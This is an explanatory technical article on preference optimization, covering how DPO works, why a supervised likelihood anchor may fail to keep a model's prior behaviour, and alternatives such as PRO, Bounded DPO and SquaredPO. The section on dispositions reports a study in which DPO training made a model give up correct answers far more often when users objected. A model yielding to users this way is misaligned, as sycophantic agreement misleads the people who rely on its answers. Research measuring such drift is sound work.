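# Likelihood anchors in preference optimization: when a supervised term preserves a model's prior behaviour

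## What preference optimization trains and what a likelihood anchor adds

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y+ that a person or another model judged better, and a rejected response y−. Developers usually pretrain a model on a large body of text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then use preference pairs to change which answers it favours. The best-known version is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert cites Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, as recent models trained with DPO, but considers it a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

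A likelihood anchor is a term that developers add to a preference loss to keep the likelihood of selected text, most often the chosen response, from falling. They hope this will also keep the rest of the model's behaviour roughly unchanged. Whether it does depends on what the preference loss does alone and on how one defines unchanged behaviour.

### The likelihood of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

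π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here π is the policy, the usual name for the model in training. A product of several hundred numbers below one is extremely small, so people usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the response has a probability of 0.1 and a log-likelihood of −2.30 (all logarithms here are natural). Long responses tend to have lower log-likelihoods simply because they have more tokens. Some losses therefore divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, as *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) does in the score it trains on.

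Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model example responses and minimizes their negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log π(y|x). The three-token response has an NLL of 2.30, which would reach zero only if the model gave that response a probability of one. The loss raises the probability of the examples without specifying which other responses should lose probability, so unwanted responses can also become more likely. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-Chat on correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The likelihood of incorrect solutions to the same problems also rose, and stayed close to that of the correct ones. Preference pairs address this by also giving the model a response to move away from.

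One more quantity is needed before DPO: a measure of how far a model has moved. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy to a reference model π_ref is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses y sampled from π.

The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference gives them probabilities of 0.5 each while the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.37, while KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference's responses, is 0.51. The first direction mainly penalizes a policy for producing responses that the reference rarely produces, while the reverse mainly penalizes it for giving low probability to responses that the reference often produces. SFT corresponds to the reverse direction, because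 minimizing NLL on text drawn from a source is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from that source to the policy.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers trained a separate reward model on the preference pairs and then trained the policy to get high scores from it. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective and use algebra to remove the reward model in four steps.

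1. Suppose a reward r(x, y) scores every response. The aim is the policy that maximizes the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and β sets the price of moving away from it.

2. This problem has an exact solution: π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Every response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible responses, and dividing by it brings the total back to one. To see why this is optimal, divide the objective by −β and rearrange. The result is KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x), which is smallest when π equals π_opt, because Z(x) does not depend on π.

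3. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The reward is now an expression in the policy that would be optimal for it.

4. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices, sets the probability that a judge prefers y+ to y− at σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Substituting the reward from step 3, the term β log Z(x) appears twice and cancels. This is what makes the method practical, since nobody can sum over all possible responses.

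What remains depends on a single number per pair, the margin:

m = [log π(y+|x) − log π_ref(y+|x)] − [log π(y−|x) − log π_ref(y−|x)]

DPO trains the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

L_DPO = −log σ(β × m)

averaged over the pairs.

In an example pair with β = 0.1, the reference gives y+ a log-likelihood of −40 and y− a log-likelihood of −42. The policy starts equal to the reference, so m = 0, σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. After some updates, the policy gives −38 and −50. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected response has lost 8, so m = 10, β × m = 1 and the loss is 0.313. Each update pushes log π(y+|x) up and log π(y−|x) down with a strength of β × σ(−β × m), which has fallen from 0.050 to 0.027. The strength would be above 0.050 if m were negative, meaning that the policy favoured y+ over y− less than the reference does.

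This procedure pulls the policy towards the reference only through β and the reference log-likelihoods inside the margin, without computing a KL divergence. With β = 0.5, the same margin of 10 would reduce the loss to 0.007 and leave almost no gradient. In this sense, a large β keeps the policy closer to the reference than a small β does.

If the same training, at β = 0.1, had ended at −45 and −57 instead, the log-likelihood of the chosen response would have fallen by 5 and that of the rejected response by 15. The margin would again be 10 and the loss 0.313, but the policy would be about 148 times less likely to produce the chosen response than before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this outcome likelihood displacement, meaning that the preference loss improves while the log-likelihood of the chosen responses falls.

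### The anchored loss

The usual remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response:

L = L_pref + λ × NLL(y+)

L_pref is the preference loss, either DPO or a loss that doesn't use a reference model, and λ is the weight of the anchor. In the example, the DPO loss is 0.313 whether the log-probability of the chosen response y+ rose to −38 or fell to −45. If y+ is 50 tokens long, the NLL is averaged over those tokens, and λ = 1, the anchored loss is lower when the log-probability rose (0.313 + 0.76 = 1.07) than when it fell (0.313 + 0.90 = 1.21).

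A value of λ means little to someone comparing recipes unless they know how each one normalizes the NLL. Pang and colleagues divide the NLL by the length of the response, whereas *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the plain −log π(y+|x) and treats it as a regularizer, a term that restrains the main loss. Without the division, the anchor in the example would contribute 38 or 45 at λ = 1 and far outweigh the DPO term.

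The anchor is meant to keep the chosen text likely, and in experiments by Pang and colleagues it did. They sampled many solutions to each mathematics problem and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The log-likelihood of the chosen solutions fell during training under plain DPO but rose when the NLL term was added. After one round, accuracy on the test problems was 61.8% without the term and 73.1% with it. This is good evidence for anchoring when the chosen text is what one wants the model to produce. But the test problems came from the same dataset as the training problems, so the result is not evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour.

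Supervised terms of this kind are older than DPO, and researchers added them for different reasons. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, April 2023) added the NLL of the highest-reward response to a loss that ranks several responses, weighting the two parts equally, so that the model would learn the best response as well as the order. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the same month as DPO, added λ × NLL to a ranking loss on pairs to keep the policy close to the fine-tuned model without holding a second copy of its weights in memory. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), had already mixed ordinary pretraining text into reinforcement learning to recover performance lost on public benchmarks. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents RRHF and SLiC-HF in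 a common notation, where their supervised terms look identical despite their different purposes.

### What "preserved" can mean

The claim that training preserved a model's prior behaviour can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the chosen responses are still as likely as before, that the model's general capabilities are intact, or that dispositions the training data did not address have not changed.

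The likelihood of the chosen responses is the easiest to check, since it requires only the training pairs and the model before and after training. Razin and colleagues define displacement over a dataset as a fall in the average log-likelihood of its chosen responses. But a fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model writes worse. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, and the chosen responses became less likely. Yet the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4, rose from 18.8% to 21.7%, though the uncorrected rate hardly changed. Their explanation is that a few tokens account for much of the fall. In many responses, the token that fell most lost about 10 in log-likelihood, while most tokens moved by less than 2.5 in either direction.

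Measuring general capabilities requires benchmarks on other tasks. Im and colleagues tested three models on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common-sense reasoning before training, after DPO, and after DPO with an added SFT term on the chosen responses. The table gives the average change across the seven benchmarks, in points, and the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

| Model | Benchmarks, DPO | Benchmarks, DPO + NLL | Win rate before | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, DPO + NLL |
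|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −2.80 | +3.88 | 18.2% | 23.7% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −3.25 | +0.53 | 18.8% | 21.7% | 4.1% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | −1.58 | −4.89 | 4.5% | 9.0% | 2.7% |

For Mistral, the anchor seems to have worked on both the benchmarks and the open-ended answers, if a smaller gain in win rate is acceptable. For Llama, it preserved the benchmark average but ruined the open-ended answers, and for OLMo it left both worse than before training. The anchored runs were baselines for a rival regularizer that the same researchers propose, and a better-tuned anchor might have done less damage. Even so, a reader who saw only Llama's benchmark results would have missed the damage to its open-ended answers.

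Dispositions are harder still, because they may not appear in the training pairs or in a standard benchmark. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions and followed each answer with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave way 12% of the time before the DPO stage and 32% of the time after it.

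The preference data contained no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of it was multi-turn conversations, and chosen responses agreed with users no more often than rejected ones. The effect seems to have come from the difference between the models that wrote the two sides of each pair. Training on the pairs where a large model wrote the chosen response and a small model wrote the rejected one produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%.

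Blank and colleagues kept only questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, which makes the gap between capability and disposition unusually clear. An ordinary accuracy test on those 1,000 questions would have shown no change, even though the model's willingness to stand by its answers fell sharply.

Their results also give a reason to doubt that a supervised term in the loss keeps a model's disposition stable. They repeated the training with ORPO, a preference loss that includes the NLL of the chosen response, and the model gave way at least as often as under DPO. They did not test DPO with an added anchor, so the comparison is indirect. SFT on the chosen responses alone also made the model give way more often, though the increase was less than half as large as with DPO. This suggests that an anchor on this text could contribute a little to the drift.

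## What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so adding the same number to log π(y+|x) and log π(y−|x) doesn't change it. That is why the example pair in the previous section had a loss of 0.313 both when the chosen response's log-probability rose by 2 and when it fell by 5. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination. The paper adds that the gradient fades once the margin is large, whatever the absolute likelihoods, so the loss doesn't push likelihoods that have fallen back up.

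Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as one equation with two unknowns. Suppose a developer assumes each label has a 10/11 probability of being correct and trains towards that figure instead of towards certainty. With β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one, the loss is lowest when the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.004 and 0.0002. (The paper prints 0.001 instead of 0.004, which doesn't give the required ratio.) The first solution raises both probabilities from their reference values, and the second lowers both. They can't rise indefinitely, because their sum can't exceed one, but they can fall all the way towards zero.

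The accuracy that developers monitor during training has the same limitation. It is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is more likely, relative to the rejected one, under the policy than under the reference model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that both responses may lose probability while this accuracy improves, so higher accuracy does not establish that the model writes better. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and found little or no correlation between DPO's accuracy on pairs and the quality of the summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

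### One comparison and three responses

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example with no prompt and only three possible responses, a, b and c. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The data consists of a single comparison, in which a judge preferred a to b. Because the reference gives a and b the same probability, its terms cancel and the DPO loss becomes

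L = log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β)

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when π(b) = 0 and π(a) > 0, however the probability is split between a and c. One solution gives 0.5 to each, for an average reward of 0.5, which is lower than the untrained reference's 0.675.

Training never quite reaches π(b) = 0, but the problem appears well before then. The table compares two policies that training could produce, with β = 0.1.

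| Policy | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | DPO loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.675 |
| Probability moves to a | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.589 | 0.95 |
| Probability moves to c | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.909 | 0.493 | 0.09 |

The worst policy has the lowest loss, because it makes a 90 times as likely as b, against 9 times in the row above.

Adding an anchor on a, −λ log π(a), leaves only one minimum, at π(a) = 1. But the anchor works this well because a single response can take all the probability. In a language model, a chosen response with a log-likelihood of −40 has a probability of about 4 in 10^18. Even if an anchor made it a thousand times as likely, practically all the probability would still belong to other responses, which appear in neither term.

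Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a general version. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for every response. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum exactly when the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero while every chosen response keeps some probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore end up on text outside the training data. Real models do not have a separate parameter for every response, but Fisch and colleagues argue that the assumptions are closer to practice than they look, because datasets typically have one or a few comparisons per prompt and models have billions of parameters.

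### Why the KL penalty does not close the gap

DPO is derived from an objective with an explicit KL penalty, which averages over every response the policy can produce. Under that objective, a policy that shifted probability to c without any reward for doing so would be penalized. The DPO loss, however, inverts the objective's solution. It computes a reward from the policy, β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, and every policy is the KL-penalized optimum for its own computed reward. The last policy in the table is optimal for rewards of −0.16 for a, −0.61 for b and 0.22 for c. These rewards agree with the judge's one comparison, and the data contains no evidence about c to rule them out.

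The three probabilities must add up to one, and comparing a with b constrains only their ratio, so one quantity remains free. Comparing c with a or b would fix it, provided that judges sometimes disagreed, so that the preference rates were strictly between zero and one. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum when the comparisons sample every response with positive probability. A language model's preference dataset cannot cover every response, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 responses of 50 tokens, and the dataset usually holds two per prompt.

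The common claim that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a strong assumption. According to *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), the reward implied by the policy must match the true reward on every prompt and response, which supervised training cannot guarantee in general. Without that match, DPO enforces the KL penalty only on the data distribution, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) can grow without bound when the data cover the response space poorly.

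*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026) shows that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective that puts no restraint on responses outside the preference data. Replacing the KL penalty in the original objective with a sum over only the responses in the data gives exactly the same loss. Under this weaker objective, the optimum gives each response in the data at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some unseen response has at least as high a reward.

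The 37%, or 1/e, comes from the formula for KL divergence, which sums π_ref × t log t over all responses, where t = π/π_ref. The term t log t is lowest at t = 1/e. If the sum covers only two responses, both can shrink to 37% of their reference probability, but if it covers every response, they can't all shrink because their probabilities must add up to one. This result is about optimal policies and doesn't prove that a DPO run of ordinary length will reach one.

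### What β controls

Liu and colleagues point out that β changes the size of a pair's gradient but not its direction. In Asadi and colleagues' example with softened labels, β also sets a target margin of log(10)/β, which is 2.3 at β = 1 and 23 at β = 0.1. Ordinary labels set no target, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can slow training's approach to a degenerate policy but cannot change which policy it approaches.

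Speed still matters because developers stop after a limited number of steps. Rafailov and colleagues tried seven values of β in summarization experiments on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the KL divergence at the end of training depended clearly on β. But at the same β, the smallest model moved much further from its reference than the larger ones. At settings that allowed a large divergence, the models did best after about a quarter of the data and then deteriorated as the divergence continued to grow. A developer can use β to reduce how far a model moves from its reference, but has to measure the actual distance, and β does not determine which unseen responses become more likely during training.

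### The regularizer inside the loss

Guo and colleagues trace the gap to one part of the DPO loss. For a single pair, writing z for β × m, the loss splits exactly into

−log σ(z) = −z/2 + KL(½ ‖ σ(z)) + log 2

where KL(½ ‖ σ(z)) is the divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads with probability σ(z). For the example pair with z = 1, the three terms are −0.5, 0.120 and 0.693, which add up to the familiar 0.313.

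The term −z/2 encodes the judge's preference, and it falls without limit as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The KL term is a regularizer that stays the same if the "chosen" and "rejected" labels are swapped, and it is zero when π/π_ref is the same for both responses.

Averaged over all pairs of possible responses, the regularizer is zero only when π/π_ref is the same for every response. Since probabilities sum to one, the policy must then equal the reference. Ordinary DPO loses this guarantee because it computes the regularizer only on the pairs in the dataset. On a single pair, the regularizer is zero for any policy that multiplies both reference probabilities by the same factor, even one millionth. The preference term does not prevent this, because it too depends only on the difference in log(π/π_ref) between the two responses.

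Because the regularizer needs no labels, one can in principle compute it on every response while keeping the preference term on the labelled ones. Guo and colleagues prove that any optimum of this complete loss has a constant C with three properties:

- π/π_ref equals C for every response outside the data.
- π/π_ref is above C for labelled responses that win more often than they lose.
- π/π_ref is below C for labelled responses that lose more often than they win.

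An optimum exists if the regularizer has enough weight. With β = 1, half of the regularizer's sampling weight on c, and the smallest overall weight for which the proof guarantees an optimum, the only solution in the three-response example is 0.68 for a, 0.24 for b and 0.09 for c, with C = 0.89. Response a gains, as it should, and c stays close to its original 0.10. The anchored loss would have moved all the probability to a.

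No one can compute this sum for a language model, so the practical method, Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), groups all unseen responses into one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which DPO computes anyway, so the extra computation is negligible. However, PRO gives up control over how probability moves within the hyper response. Guo and colleagues consider this acceptable because the hyper response's total probability is fixed and most unseen responses start out extremely unlikely. But for responses of realistic length, the hyper response holds nearly all the probability both before and after training, so fixing its total is a loose constraint. PRO determines the likelihoods of the labelled responses, but off-target behaviour depends almost entirely on how probability moves within the hyper response.

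The experimental results are encouraging within those limits. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and took each method's best result over a range of β. The version of PRO for preference pairs scored 29.0% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 19.2% for DPO. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.2%, compared with 18.4% for DPO. On ARC, TruthfulQA and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning, the two methods' scores differed by about half a point or less.

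Another of their experiments separates the effect of β from that of the regularizer. They trained Pythia-6.9B on individual responses labelled good or bad, after discarding 99% of the good ones. PRO produced repetitive, meaningless text and won only 5.6% of comparisons. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold did not solve the problem, but raising the regularizer's weight from 2.5 to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%.

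### Bounding the effect of the rejected response

Other remedies change how the loss treats the pair, without adding unseen responses to it. Asadi and colleagues supply the missing equation by penalizing any change in log π(y+|x) + log π(y−|x). In their example, holding this sum exactly constant would give the chosen response a probability of 0.063 and the rejected one 0.0032. These are the only values that have both the required ratio and the original product.

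*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the criticism that the anchor comes to dominate the DPO term and can move the model away from the reference. In DPO + NLL, the upward push on log π(y+|x) has a strength of β × σ(−β × m) + λ. At the common settings of β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the DPO part is never more than a tenth of the anchor's, and it shrinks as the margin m grows while λ stays constant. When Cho and colleagues mapped the loss for a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, λ values of 0.01 and 0.1 were too small to correct DPO's flaw, 1 worked well, and 10 led far from the reference.

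Their alternative, Bounded DPO, replaces π(y−|x) in the margin with a mixture, w × π(y−|x) + (1 − w) × π_ref(y−|x). The mixture cannot fall below (1 − w) × π_ref(y−|x), however unlikely the rejected response becomes. At w = 0.5, the rejected response can contribute at most log 2, or 0.69, to the margin, so any further increase has to come from the chosen response.

This also puts a lower bound on the chosen response's likelihood. The margin starts at zero, so it cannot be negative if the loss on the pair has not risen since. The chosen response has then kept at least as large a share of its reference probability as the mixture has, and that share is at least 1 − w. At w = 0.5, the chosen response's log-likelihood cannot fall by more than 0.69. But this holds only for a pair whose own loss has not risen, and in a large dataset the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

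In the three-response example, Bounded DPO and the anchor have the same minimum, π(a) = 1, so they differ in how hard they push towards it. Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO + NLL drove the chosen responses towards a probability of one and moved far from the reference in KL divergence, whereas Bounded DPO and DPO-Positive stayed close. DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its reference likelihood. Such long training on so little data exaggerates the difference. The table gives their results, in percent, after more normal training. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

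| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO + NLL | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO scored highest every time, but usually by about a point. IFEval has 541 instructions and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the ranking is at most weak evidence that Bounded DPO is better.

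### Replacing the KL divergence

Pipano and colleagues go back to the objective behind DPO and change the divergence. KL belongs to a family of measures that add up π_ref × f(t), where f is some function of t = π/π_ref. For suitable functions, the derivation leads to

L = −log σ(β × f′(t+) − β × f′(t−))

where f′ is the slope of f, and t+ and t− are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. The choice f(t) = t log t gives DPO. Since the minimum of that function at 0.37 was the source of the earlier result about shrinking probabilities, Pipano and colleagues look for functions with a minimum at one or above and call them displacement-resistant. Their method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which has its minimum at exactly one.

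The slope of this function is (log t)/t, so SquaredPO is DPO with each log-ratio divided by its own ratio. If a response has fallen to half its reference probability, its effective β doubles. The formula also keeps movements small. Because (log t)/t peaks at t = e, the loss stops pushing a chosen response up once it is 2.7 times as likely as under the reference. At β = 0.01, a fall of 3.4 in the rejected response's log-likelihood lowers the loss to 0.313, while DPO would need a log-ratio margin of 100 to reach the same loss.

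Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and compared its summaries with those of the original model. They included χPO, an earlier method whose minimum lies between those of the other two.

| Loss | Minimum of f | Win rate, 1 epoch | Win rate, 2 epochs | Win rate, 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
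| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

After four epochs, chosen responses had lost likelihood under both methods, but less under SquaredPO than under DPO, as the theory predicts. Among chosen responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch, the decline continued in every later epoch for 99.6% under DPO and 4.2% under SquaredPO.

But a win rate of 51% also means the model barely improved on its starting point. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings throughout, and tuning might help SquaredPO. Still, some fall in likelihood may be unavoidable if the model is to learn anything. Rafailov and colleagues observe that developers often fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses first. If those responses then resemble samples from the reference, the average change in their log-likelihood is roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference.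 In their experiments, summaries improved at first as this average fell, and got worse only beyond a certain point.

SquaredPO does not remove the underdetermination either. The derivation requires f′(t) to go to minus infinity as t goes to zero, so every loss in this family approaches zero as π(b) does, however much probability c receives. Pipano and colleagues prove that displacement resistance is necessary to prevent the fall in likelihood, but they do not prove that it is sufficient.

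### Where the probability goes

The DPO loss permits a very wide range of outcomes, and the network and optimizer determine which one occurs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that two policies can improve the same preference objective while redistributing probability in very different ways, because changing one output of a softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, also changes the others.

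Fisch and colleagues analyse a simple model that has one score per word and ignores word order. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "answer", "is", "yes" and "no", all equally likely at first, and the judge prefers "the answer is yes" to "the answer is no". The three shared words cancel out of the margin, so DPO can only raise the score of "yes" and lower that of "no". Once each score has moved by 2, the margin is 4. But "yes" now has a 70% probability at every position, which leaves less for the shared words, so the probability of the chosen response has fallen from 0.0016 to 0.0006. The probability of "yes yes yes yes" has risen from 0.0016 to 0.24.

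If the network had a separate score for each whole response, the same gradient would have moved probability directly from "the answer is no" to the chosen response, "the answer is yes". Language models fall between these extremes, since they take word order into account but use the same parameters for every response. Razin and colleagues trace likelihood displacement in language models to the geometry of their embeddings, the vectors that represent text inside the network.

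## Finding the preference pairs that push probability away

When a chosen response loses probability, other responses must gain it, and the harm depends on which ones. Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, if the chosen response is "No", a shift to "no" is harmless, but a shift to "Yes" means the model has learned the opposite of what its developer wanted. Pipano and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall towards zero.

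The DPO loss allows both kinds, since it doesn't change when the two responses shift together. But some preference pairs cause far more displacement than others, and a developer can identify many of these high-displacement pairs before training.

### Training on a single word

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, large datasets, long responses, or the SFT phase before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that it can happen with one prompt and one-token responses. Their prompts asked a model whether a statement was something it would say. After a short SFT phase on one-word answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, with β = 0.1, one word as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. They did this ten times for each combination of model and words, and kept only the runs in which the loss fell throughout.

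The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability between any two steps, and the tokens that had gained the most probability by step 100. A token with a leading space, such as " Yes", differs from the same word without one.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall | Main gains after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | " Yes" +0.60, "Yes" +0.18 |
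| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | " No" +0.44, " no" +0.40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | "Yes" +0.71, " Yes" +0.19 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No" +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | " yes" +0.69, "yes" +0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure" +0.86 |

The large falls are measured from the chosen word's peak during training. The displacement was benign by the end, because after 100 steps the chosen word was still more likely than before DPO in four of the six rows, and variants of the same word had taken its place in the other two.

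The catastrophic shifts happened earlier in training. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 0.40 in the first five steps, and "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most probability in all eight stable runs. By step 25, " no" had gained 0.90. Ordinary preference training uses each pair only a few times, so the early steps are probably more relevant. A developer who checks only the final model could easily miss these early shifts.

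Razin and colleagues saw similar falls in models that had skipped the SFT phase. Llama-3-8B's probability for "Yes", for instance, fell from 0.94 to 0.10. Displacement can therefore occur without SFT, though SFT may still affect its severity. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of DPO's gradients, which found that the outcome depends strongly on the SFT model that training starts from.

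### How embeddings direct the update

To choose the next token, a language model computes a hidden embedding h, a vector that represents the prompt and the tokens so far. Every token z in the vocabulary also has a vector, called its unembedding W_z. The token's score in the softmax is the inner product W_z · h. Razin and colleagues simplify by treating the hidden embeddings as parameters that training can adjust directly, instead of as outputs of a network.

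For a pair with one-token responses, an update then has three effects:

1. It moves h in the direction W_y+ − W_y−, because this increases the margin.
2. The move changes the score of every token z in proportion to W_z · (W_y+ − W_y−). The tokens that gain most are those that align with the difference between the two words, whether or not they resemble the chosen word.
3. The update also moves W_y+ towards h and W_y− away from it, which raises the chosen word's score directly.

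The chosen word becomes less likely when the second effect outweighs the third.

Suppose one coordinate of the unembeddings encodes how affirmative a word is, with −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes", and that "No" and "Never" agree in all other coordinates. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1 in that coordinate, so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes h more affirmative. If h moves by 1 in that coordinate, and we ignore the third effect, the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" change by −1, −2 and +2. If their probabilities were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 before the change, they become 0.28, 0.01 and 0.71. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

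Measurements on real unembeddings, which have thousands of coordinates, fit this picture. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the unembedding of "No" and a perpendicular component of length 3.14. The perpendicular component was also larger in the other five combinations. Directions among unembeddings often carry meaning, so an update along such a difference can favour words that have little to do with the chosen one.

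For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter too. The model uses the same unembeddings at every position of every response, so lowering the scores of the rejected tokens also lowers scores in the chosen response wherever its hidden embeddings are similar. The exact formula for the change in log π(y+|x) contains the inner product of every hidden embedding in y+ with every one in y−, each multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Most of these coefficients, over 69% on average, were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined. They therefore set them all to one, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

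CHES(y+, y−) = S+ · S− − S+ · S+

S+ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of y+, and S− is the same sum for y−. If S+ is (3, 1) and S− is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If S− is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. The higher the score, the more similarly the model represents the two responses, and the more displacement we should expect.

To compute the score, a developer runs the prompt with each response through the starting model and records the last hidden embedding at every position from the end of the prompt to the second-to-last token of the response. Summing these vectors for each response gives S+ and S−. This takes one forward pass over the dataset and no gradients.

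For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a pair with a long rejected response tends to have a high CHES score, because more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses are positive. The length-normalized version of CHES averages over positions instead of summing.

### Does the score predict displacement?

Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, a smaller set of human preferences. They took five groups of 512 pairs from each dataset: the lowest-scoring pairs, the highest-scoring pairs, and three groups centred on the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a separate copy of each model on each group for one epoch of DPO.

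On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's scores, the more likelihood its chosen responses lost, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more likely. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO, a preference loss that aims for a fixed margin.

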